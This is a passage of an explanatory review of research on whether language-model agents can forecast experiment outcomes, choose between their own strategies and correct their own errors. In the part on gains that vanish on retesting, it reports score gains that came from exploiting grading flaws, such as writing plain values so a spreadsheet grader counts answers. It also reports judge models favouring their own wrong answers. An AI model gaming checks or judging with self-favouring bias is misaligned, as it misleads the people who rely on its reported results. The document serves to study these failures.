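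Newer untrained models beat chance, but not by much. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the rise comes from better models. Removing near-ties makes the choice easier, and the models in the last two studies saw the actual code. But the choice of model clearly matters. When Wang and colleagues gave 13 models the same set of training experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62.

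A small advantage in comparing pairs also doesn't let a model reliably pick the best option from a longer list. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two programs 61% of the time, but Zheng and colleagues found that it picked the best of five only 31% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical predictions, because a choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better one is. They chose eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and started each from a middling solution. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed 12 changes per competition, for a total of 288 ideas. Half were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to look reasonable but worsen it, so that the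 results would include both gains and losses. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas, and the researchers ran it.

Five models then predicted each idea's new score from the existing code and its score, the proposal, and the code changes. The researchers measured the predictions by R², which is 0 if predictions and outcomes have no linear relationship and 1 if that relationship is perfect. They also measured how often each model correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall.

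| Model | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Only about 43% of the ideas raised the score, so always predicting a fall would have been right up to 57% of the time. All five models did better than that. Under a simple bell-curve model, Opus's top choice would on average achieve about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average idea, and Kimi's would achieve about 36%. These shares are the square roots of the models' R² values. Results varied widely between competitions, and Opus's R² ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for classifying toxic comments.

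Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate the largest changes, because they partly result from things it couldn't foresee. An agent choosing an experiment needs to know how large a change to expect after a given prediction. Judging by the published figures, when Opus predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. By that measure, Opus slightly exaggerated the effects of its ideas, and the other four models exaggerated more.

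More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but it hardly changed for GLM and Kimi. The three strongest models also did worse when they saw the proposal without the code. A description of the data with 20 sample rows helped only Opus. Most of the differences from added context were small enough to be noise.

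Nobody had published the results of these 288 changes, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But people have discussed these competitions online for years, and the models may have learned what tends to work in each one. In one competition, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. Fable proposed telling the program whether the giver's username was known, which is an obvious clue that somebody gave a pizza. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus had predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi had predicted a fall. Opus may have worked out from the code that the change would help, or remembered it from a discussion of the competition.

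### Judging one's own ideas

An agent choosing what to try next needs to know more than which idea is better in general. It also needs to know which one it can carry out. If a failed attempt leaves the score unchanged, then:

expected gain = chance of carrying the idea out properly × gain if it does

Suppose one idea would raise a score by 10 points, but the agent can implement it properly only 30% of the time. Another would raise the score by 4 points, and the agent can implement it 90% of the time. The expected gains are 3 and 3.6 points, so the agent should try the second idea even though the first would raise the score more if it were implemented properly. The earlier tests of confidence involve predicting success on a single task, so they cover only the chance of carrying it out, not the size of the gain.

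The two studies of published papers test judgement of ideas in general, because human researchers had carried out the work. Zheng and colleagues used programs written by agents but included only those that ran successfully, so their test also leaves out much of what can go wrong.

Bansal and colleagues come closer to testing this, since GPT-6 Astra, Fable and Kimi forecast the results of ideas they had proposed and implemented themselves. To look for *self-preference*, a tendency to expect more from one's own ideas, the researchers compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other four models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's overall optimism. On average, models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. This rules out strong self-preference in this setting, but it doesn't show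 that the models understood their own ideas better than others did, and the best forecaster, Opus, hadn't proposed any of the ideas.

How often a model's proposals work is also some evidence of its judgement. When asked for ideas that would improve the score, Fable succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi 52%. Coding skill probably explains little of the difference between Fable and Kimi. In a separate experiment, each implemented both its own ideas and the other's, and 58 of 66 ideas changed the score by nearly the same amount whichever model wrote the code. However, these were small tasks with precise instructions. The main analysis also left out 19 ideas, some because their runs had failed, and an agent's ability to execute an idea matters most in failed runs. *MLE-World* (2026) keeps failed runs when training a model to predict what programs will do, because predictors that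 learn only from successful runs are least accurate on faulty code.

Foster and colleagues tested how well an agent chose among its own proposals. At each step, Qwen3.6-27B proposed 15 changes, compared them in a knockout tournament, and ran only the winner. Over 20 machine-learning tasks, with failed submissions scored as zero, the average score rose from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711. Always choosing the change that scored best in validation would have given 0.748, so the model's choices achieved about 42% of the possible gain. The agent also matched the final score of random choice in about 15 hours instead of 24. The advantage was modest, since a run with this selection beat a run without it about 59% of the time. In another version, small pilot experiments before each choice raised the score to 0.729, but choosing with trial results is a different ability from predicting what will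 work without them.

*Rehearse* also used the same model to propose changes and judge them, and counted crashes as failures. In its tests on training a small language model, having the proposing model suggest five changes and then running the first one improved the result by 6.9%, about the same as having it suggest only one. Letting it choose among the five raised the improvement to 8.4%. When it could also see similar changes it had already tried and whether they had worked, the improvement reached 10.7%.

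Such records seem especially useful late in a run. When models compared pairs of changes from the public logs without seeing any history, they were right 82.8% of the time early on, counting only pairs where they gave the same answer in both orders. Their accuracy fell to 56.9% once the program had accumulated three or more successful changes, although they gave consistent answers slightly more often. Showing them the outcomes of similar earlier attempts raised late accuracy to 83.5%.

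Wang and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, using 2,653 experiments they had run themselves. Giving models records of past experiments raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one set of experiments, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. With records, the weakest of the 13 models did slightly better than the strongest did without them. An agent's own log could be more useful still, because it would show which kinds of ideas the agent tends to implement badly.

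## Can an agent tell which of its strategies was better after trying them?

A record of past attempts helps an agent only if it correctly shows which attempts went better. This is hard to get right even when every result is a clear pass or fail. Suppose again that the new version of a bug-fixing skill fixes 58 of 100 test bugs and the old one fixed 50. Even if both versions have a 50% chance of fixing each bug, the new one will finish at least eight ahead about one time in seven. Many self-improving agents choose between versions on much less evidence, such as one attempt at each of 18 tasks.

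Zeng and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle for agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts, skills and code. Their *Resolution Hypothesis* is that such agents can propose better versions of these but can't reliably identify which versions are better. The *resolution* of an evaluation is the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. When the available improvements are smaller than that, choosing by score is little better than choosing at random.

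### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

A language model does something slightly different each time it attempts a task, so the same skill gets a different score each time someone tests it. The skill's true quality is its average score over many repeated tests, and any single score is:

observed score = true quality + evaluation noise

The typical size of the noise, its standard deviation, is written σ. Scores also vary for another reason. If an improvement method starts twice from the same skill, it will probably end with two different skills, and one may really be better than the other. The standard deviation of true quality across such runs is written τ. The squares of the two add up:

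variance of a reported score = σ² + τ²

An agent choosing between two particular skills only needs to account for σ. A researcher comparing two improvement methods also has to account for variation between the skills a method produces, because every run produces a new one.

Zeng and colleagues measured σ and τ by running seven improvement methods a total of 1,030 times and testing each resulting artifact 8 or 16 times. Evaluation noise was largest on Terminal-Bench, where σ reached 4.5 percentage points. The score of a method run once and tested once on Terminal-Bench had a typical combined standard deviation of 4.1 points. In nine papers on such methods, the new method beat the strongest competing method by a median of 3.4 points. Those papers reported 171 results, none with an estimate of variance and only six averaged over more than one run.

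A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size:

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / margin²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 accounts for the variation in both methods' scores. With a margin of 3.4 points and a standard deviation of 4.1, the result is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.1² / 3.4², or 22.8, so each method needs 23 runs. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of runs. Testing each artifact many times would reduce the 23 runs to about three, because most of the variation on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise. When the researchers simulated a results table with one run per method, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

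### Are some of the candidates really better?

Poor resolution matters only if an agent's candidates differ in quality. To test whether they do, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills based on records of attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average skill succeeded 49.2% of the time. Using the best of the 100 for each task, which is oracle best-of-k with skills in place of answers, raised the success rate to 61.8%.

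Most of that rise is luck. The best of 100 noisy results will look good even if the skills are identical, and in simulations the best of 100 identical skills reached 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences, but their size depends on a statistical assumption about how much skills can vary. Other reasonable versions of that assumption gave 2.2 to 6.4 points, and the lowest figure was within the margin of error.

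The best single skill, used on all ten tasks, succeeded 57.5% of the time, 8.3 points above the average. Luck could explain much of that lead, because each skill had only 160 attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, the luckiest of 100 identical skills would be expected to finish about ten points above the average, though uneven difficulty makes that figure smaller. Some skills in the pool are probably better than others, but their advantage seems to be a few points rather than twelve.

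### Picking the better of two skills

The researchers tested selection on another 100 skills and 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Most selectors saw one attempt with each skill, and the researchers used the other attempts to estimate which skill was really better.

| Selector | How often it picked the better skill |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Pass or fail on one attempt | 49.7% |
| Selection rules from two published methods, with two attempts | 48.6% |
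| Model comparing two attempts | 49.0% |
| Model scoring each attempt separately | 45.4% |
| Model listing errors and their causes, then scoring | 46.9% |

None of the selectors beat guessing. They may have judged poorly, or one attempt may not contain enough information for any selector to tell which strategy was better.

For selectors that use only pass or fail, simple arithmetic settles the matter. Suppose one skill succeeds at a task 55% of the time and another 45%. An agent tries each once, keeps the one that succeeded, and tosses a coin if the results are the same. It will keep the better skill 55% of the time. In general:

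chance of keeping the better skill = 50% + half the difference in success rates

Even an agent that reads the results perfectly can't do much better than chance unless one skill is far better. With 16 attempts at each skill, it would choose correctly a little over 70% of the time, and it would need about 80 at each to reach 90%.

The model judges' results are harder to interpret. The judges read a record of the whole attempt but weren't told whether it had succeeded. A judge that always worked out the result would only match the pass-or-fail rule, which was no better than guessing. To do better, it would have to notice something the result doesn't reveal, such as a skill that led the agent to test its work properly in an attempt that failed for an unrelated reason. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the judge may have had limited ability and that its errors added to the noise. They tried only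 one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and didn't show it many attempts with each skill, which would help to distinguish a poor judge from poor evidence.

Their best evidence that noise matters comes from keeping the selection rule the same and scoring each skill on more attempts. They ran one improvement method, SkillOpt-Lite, 16 times with a single validation attempt per task and 16 times with the average of 16 attempts. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The rule just keeps the higher-scoring skill in both cases, so greater insight doesn't explain the gain. With single attempts, an ordinary skill sometimes got a lucky score of around 80% that later candidates couldn't beat, and the run stalled within four rounds.

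The experiments therefore support the noise explanation for choices based on results. They don't show whether a model could judge its strategies well if it had good evidence about them.

The judge was the same model that had made the attempts, so in one sense it was assessing its own strategies. But it worked in a fresh conversation from a written record that any other model could have read, so the experiment didn't test for privileged access. It also covered only Terminal-Bench and only agents whose weights stay fixed. Zeng and colleagues note that retraining a model's weights may work differently, and that systems that evolve programs with repeatable scores, such as faster code for graphics chips, have shown steady gains.

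### Gains that disappear on retesting

When scores are noisy, an agent that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can miss better ones, and it tends to overestimate the one it keeps because high scores are partly luck. If an agent scores four equally good skills once each, and the noise has a standard deviation of six points, the highest score will be about six points too high on average.

Zeng and colleagues retested every artifact that two methods had produced on Terminal-Bench, using the same 18 validation tasks but eight attempts per task instead of the original one. The original scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. On retesting, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

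*PACE* (2026) uses the term *false commit* for accepting a change that brings no real improvement. An agent that reuses the same small test set in every round compares each candidate against the same noise, so false commits accumulate even if none of the candidates is any better. The paper proposes a statistical test that stays valid however many times the agent looks at the data.

A large gain is easy to detect, but it may come from a flaw in the test. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grading program read any cell containing a formula as empty. Telling the agent to write plain values raised its score by about 26 to 40 points, depending on the model. Zeng and colleagues looked for such shortcuts behind large reported gains on 12 benchmarks. Adding one well-chosen sentence to the original agent's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Where they found and repaired a grading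 flaw, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Some gains were real and large enough for even a crude selector to detect. On ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, two methods that edit the agent's code improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that limit.

An agent can also check the narrower question of whether a revision to its own code changed how it behaves. *Small but Mighty* (2026) evaluated automatically generated tests for this purpose. They rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no calls to a model. These tests can stop an agent from breaking itself, but they can't show that a revision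 will help it solve more tasks.

### The selection gap in machine-learning agents

Agents choose much better in some other settings. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents built on GLM 5.2 up to 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning competitions. An agent could produce many submissions, and it scored each one on validation data it chose itself. The submission with the highest reported score became its final entry. The *selection gap* is the difference between this entry and the submission that did best on the hidden test.

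The table compares five ways of organising the work. The scores are percentiles, the share of human entries that the submission beat.

| How the agent worked | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Short sessions, each refining the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Short sessions, each refining the best-scoring solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
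| Short sessions, balancing high scores with less explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent short sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best submissions from the long session and the independent sessions were equally good. The long session still finished five points ahead, almost entirely because its reported scores were a better guide to which submission to enter.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the independent sessions' scores weren't comparable. Suppose an agent sets aside easy examples for validation in one session and measures 92% accuracy, but sets aside harder ones in another and measures 90%. The second solution may well be better. Repeating the measurement many times within each session would reduce random noise but not this error. In a long session, the agent can avoid the problem by testing all its solutions on the same examples.

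In a 12-hour version, the researchers gave otherwise independent sessions a shared starting point with a common validation set-up. The selection gap fell from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the best submission's score also fell, from 68.0 to 63.3, so the chosen entry was no better than before. The gap may have shrunk partly because the solutions were more alike, which would make a wrong choice lose fewer points. The researchers offer incomparable scores as a hypothesis to explain the gap, but they didn't test its main prediction, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods and not with the number of submissions.

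These agents also had an easier choice than those on Terminal-Bench, because a submission is a fixed file whose score doesn't change from one attempt to the next. A skill has to work on new tasks, and a few successes are only a small sample of how it will perform.

### Building a better test first

If scores are unreliable or don't exist, an agent can try to create its own. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for office work such as reconciling spreadsheets and writing reports. Several copies of a model list what a good result must contain, and the system turns each item into a check. For a weekly report, one check recalculates the completion rate from the source data, which would catch a report that gives 92% when the data show 78%. The system tests its checks on correct, faulty and borderline examples, fixes any that fail, and then freezes them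 so that the standard can't change while the system is choosing.

In each round, an agent produces three versions of the work: a fresh attempt, one revised using the checks, and one guided by a separate hypothesis about how to do the task. Three language-model judges rank the versions using the evidence from the checks. On two sets of tasks, the chosen version scored 1.8 and 2.4 points higher out of 100 than a random choice among the same versions. These gains were 26% and 39% of what a perfect selector would have achieved.

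The checks mostly agreed with the official graders, reversing their order on 18% and 19% of pairs. These figures make the checks look somewhat more reliable than they are, because a tie doesn't count as a reversal and the system may have seen some of the versions while building the checks.

Always submitting the revised version worked nearly as well as letting the judges choose, and it was more reliable across repeated runs. Feng and colleagues calculated how often an agent succeeded in all three of its runs at a task. This happened on 56.0% and 87.5% of tasks when the agent always submitted the revision, compared with 54.0% and 83.7% when the judges chose. The judges' choices had slightly higher average scores, by 1.1 and 0.5 points. Most of the gain in reliability therefore came from using the checks to revise the work, and little or none came from choosing among the results. Building and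 running the checks also takes many extra model calls, and the researchers didn't compare the system with an ordinary agent given the same budget.

### Letting agents choose their own skills

An agent with a library of tested skills has to decide which ones to use on its next task. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents' choices with a fixed rule that assigned a set list of skills to each task. Their agents controlled a simulated robot arm in ten household tasks, such as putting two cans in a basket. After solving a task, an agent saved what it had learned as instructions, code and records of failed attempts. Before a later attempt, it read short descriptions of the saved skills and chose up to three.

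| Model | First-try success with the rule's skills | With the agent's choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 97.5% | +10 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95.0% | 97.5% | +2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.5% | 80.0% | +17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% | 52.5% | −5 points |

Each percentage comes from only 40 trials, so Fable's gain amounts to one trial and Sol's loss to two. Even Opus's gain of seven trials could plausibly be chance. The speed results were also mixed. Astra and Opus finished sooner on average with their own choices, while Fable and Sol took longer.

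The agents' choices were also quite similar to the rule's. Every agent put the skill learned on the same task first, but they differed from the rule in which other skills they added or left out. For placing a book in a desk caddy, the rule supplied only the matching skill. Fable and Sol added one for putting a bowl in a drawer, while Opus added one for putting groceries in a basket. Astra usually chose fewer skills, averaging 1.8 per task against the rule's 2.6. Xie and colleagues point out that the number of skills and their relevance changed together, so Astra may have done better because it recognised which skills were useful, or just because it had less to read.

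### Self-preference

A judge can also favour work for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Self-preference* in judging finished work means choosing one's own answer over someone else's. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) calls this harmless if the judge's own answer is better and harmful if the other answer is better. A strong model should often prefer its own work, so a high rate of self-preference doesn't by itself show bias.

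Researchers had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which only one was correct. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped any for which the judge's choice changed with the order. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although that answer was correct in only 66%. The weaker models underrated their own answers. The three larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong.

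A judge may prefer its own answers because it recognises its own writing. In harmful cases, models that identified an answer as their own were much more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng therefore replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. The same edits had less effect when a model judged others' answers, so the change wasn't mainly due to the edits making the answers worse.

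Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When each judge rewrote the competing answer in its own words, recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The researchers had expected that two answers in the same style would be impossible to tell apart. With no difference in style to go by, the judges seem to have favoured the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this *shared belief* and argue that it can't be removed completely, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

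A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only the four-point difference is a preference for its own work.

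When they reran four earlier studies with this comparison, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng had used, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 points of this were above the comparison rate. Two smaller models favoured their own wrong answers less than those of other models. The bias remained on open-ended requests, where it rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 11.9 points for the largest one tested.

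An agent comparing two of its own strategies wrote both candidate solutions, so recognising its own style shouldn't favour either one. But a false belief that it holds both when writing and when judging could still bias the comparison. If the bug-fixing agent wrongly believes that the fault is in the code that reads dates, it may prefer whichever patch edits that code, and then credit whichever method produced it, test-first or read-first.

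## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

An agent with a false belief about where a bug lies could still fix the bug if it reread its patch, saw that it had misunderstood the error message, and rewrote the patch before running anything. This is *intrinsic self-correction*, which means revising an answer with no new information from outside the model. If the agent rewrites the patch because a test failed, it is relying on outside information. Even being told "your answer is wrong" is outside information, because whoever said it has already checked the answer.

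Models often revise well when they have outside information. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turned reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver could run, and revising the programs over several rounds raised average performance from 54.6% to 78.0%. But a model also has to use the information. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool for checking whether web links worked. In the final answers, 0.6% of links from GPT-5.1 were dead, compared with 7.5% from GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

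### Early gains that depended on the right answers

In 2023, several groups reported that language models reasoned better when they criticised and revised their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of the best-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Revision ended as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

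With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% within two rounds of revision. Guessing at random among the untried options would have raised it almost as much, to 87.9%, because two more guesses would find the right answer half the time. Without the rule, GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, and its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4 was more stable, but its accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K still fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%.

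Huang and colleagues also found that some comparisons were unfair. In one task, the model had to write text that included every word on a list, but the first prompt was less clear about this than the later request for feedback. When they made the first prompt clearer, the first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. Two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

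### How often a model can afford to be wrong about its mistakes

Whether revision helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils:

accuracy after revision = accuracy × (1 − spoil rate) + (1 − accuracy) × repair rate

Suppose a model is 80% accurate, spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it spoils 8 of the 80 right ones and repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 78%. It repairs mistakes at three times the rate at which it spoils right answers, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. To break even:

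repair rate / spoil rate = accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, revision raises its accuracy only if the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than four times the spoil rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). At 95%, the repair rate must be more than nineteen times the spoil rate. At 40%, revision helps even if the spoil rate is slightly higher than the repair rate. The same two rates can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

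If the two rates stay the same, further rounds take the model from 78% to 76.8% and then 76.1%. A model with the same rates that starts at 50% accuracy climbs to 60%, 66% and 69.6%. Both approach the same limit:

limit = repair rate / (repair rate + spoil rate) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured the two rates in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. When they changed the starting accuracy, the model still reached about the same final accuracy. The formula assumes that the repair rate stays constant, but the problems a model still gets wrong after several rounds are probably harder than average.

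A high repair rate doesn't prove that a model can recognise its mistakes. Suppose a model ignores its first answer and solves the problem again, with an 80% chance of success each time. It will repair 80% of its wrong answers and spoil 20% of its right ones, which leaves its accuracy at 80%. Both rates are needed to show that revision works better than a fresh attempt, and even then the model may have improved by thinking for longer, without noticing any particular error.

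### Neutral prompts and planted errors

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that earlier experiments had pushed models to change their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose a field from options that included a tropical forest. When asked to "find problems" with this answer and then improve it, the model reasoned that snakes also live in other places and switched to the forest. It kept its original answer when asked instead to verify whether the field was the most appropriate choice. Liu and colleagues also recommend setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

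With these changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions rose from 75.92% to 76.00% (one more correct answer) when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% (seven more) when it gave its reasons first. The neutral prompts prevented the collapse that Huang and colleagues had seen but hardly improved on the first answers. Huang and colleagues had also tried a neutral prompt, with GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature. The model's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, or seven fewer correct answers.

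*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections that a model makes while it is still working, without being asked to check. Each model wrote the opening of a solution, a second model planted an error in it, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered version. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the pay at the wrong rate, then noticed that the problem gave a different figure and corrected the mistake.

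| Model | GSM8K accuracy | After a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |

R1 and QwQ are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through problems at length. R1 recovered from nearly all the planted errors, but Llama and Qwen, which lack this training, also recovered from many. Silver and colleagues point out that planted errors may be unusually easy to correct, because they are unlike the mistakes a model would make itself.

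### Finding an error and repairing it

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it didn't find it or because it didn't know what to do instead. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 52.9% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on most of these tasks.

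Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from that point with a different step. It corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding mistakes. That seems right but incomplete, because PaLM 2 still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers when it was told where the mistake was. Giving it the location also indicated that there was a mistake to correct.

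Even when given the correct locations of mistakes, PaLM 2 changed some right answers to wrong ones, because flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. On the object-tracking task, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

Finding errors remained difficult for later models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models that solved problems well still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution for comparison. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 also did worse at locating the first error than at judging single steps.

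Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and repaired 29%. A model can evidently repair an answer without judging it wrong, perhaps just by solving the problem again. But Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have scored well because it tended to call any solution wrong. When the models first guessed where their mistake was, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell to 15% and Haiku's to 13%. A wrong guess may have kept the model focused on the wrong part of the solution.

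A model can also become more accurate without finding any more errors. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated whether 1,000 reasoning steps were sound, then revised its ratings. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, mainly because the number of sound steps it wrongly flagged fell from 144 to 76. The published figures imply that it caught 18 of the 84 unsound steps before revising and 17 afterwards. Rating every step as sound would have been 91.6% accurate. The method also used a separate set of examples to diagnose biases in the ratings, so the correction may not have been purely intrinsic.

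### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. For *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui inserted identical errors either into a model's own reply or into the user's message. When the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, one model corrected it and explained how addition works. When the same claim appeared in its own reply, it ended the reply there. Tsui measures the difference as a *blind spot*:

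blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These models could correct the errors, since they did so when the errors came from the user.

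The blind spot mattered much less for real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4% to 11%. A real mistake may reflect a false belief that the model still holds when it checks, whereas a planted error usually conflicts with what the model would have said.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar experiment with agents. They planted a wrong claim in the agent's reasoning, then presented the same claim labeled as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label increased the rate at which the agent explicitly rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The two reasoning models often rejected the claim even when it appeared only in their own reasoning, and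 the labels helped them less.

Part of this effect came from showing the claim again, separate from the rest of the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues did this with one model without attributing the claim to anyone, the model made more corrections, and adding the label increased them further. Final answers didn't improve, because the agents had often ignored the wrong claim and worked out the right answer anyway. Still, explicitly rejecting a claim could matter if the agent saves its reasoning for later tasks.

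### Training a model to correct itself

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of example replies, a typical reply contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Simply adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so the models already had some ability to correct themselves but rarely used it.

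However, copying examples of corrections doesn't always teach a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training on examples of successful revisions, revising raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. Some of the trained models learned to change almost nothing. Others learned to correct the original model's mistakes, but after training they made different mistakes.

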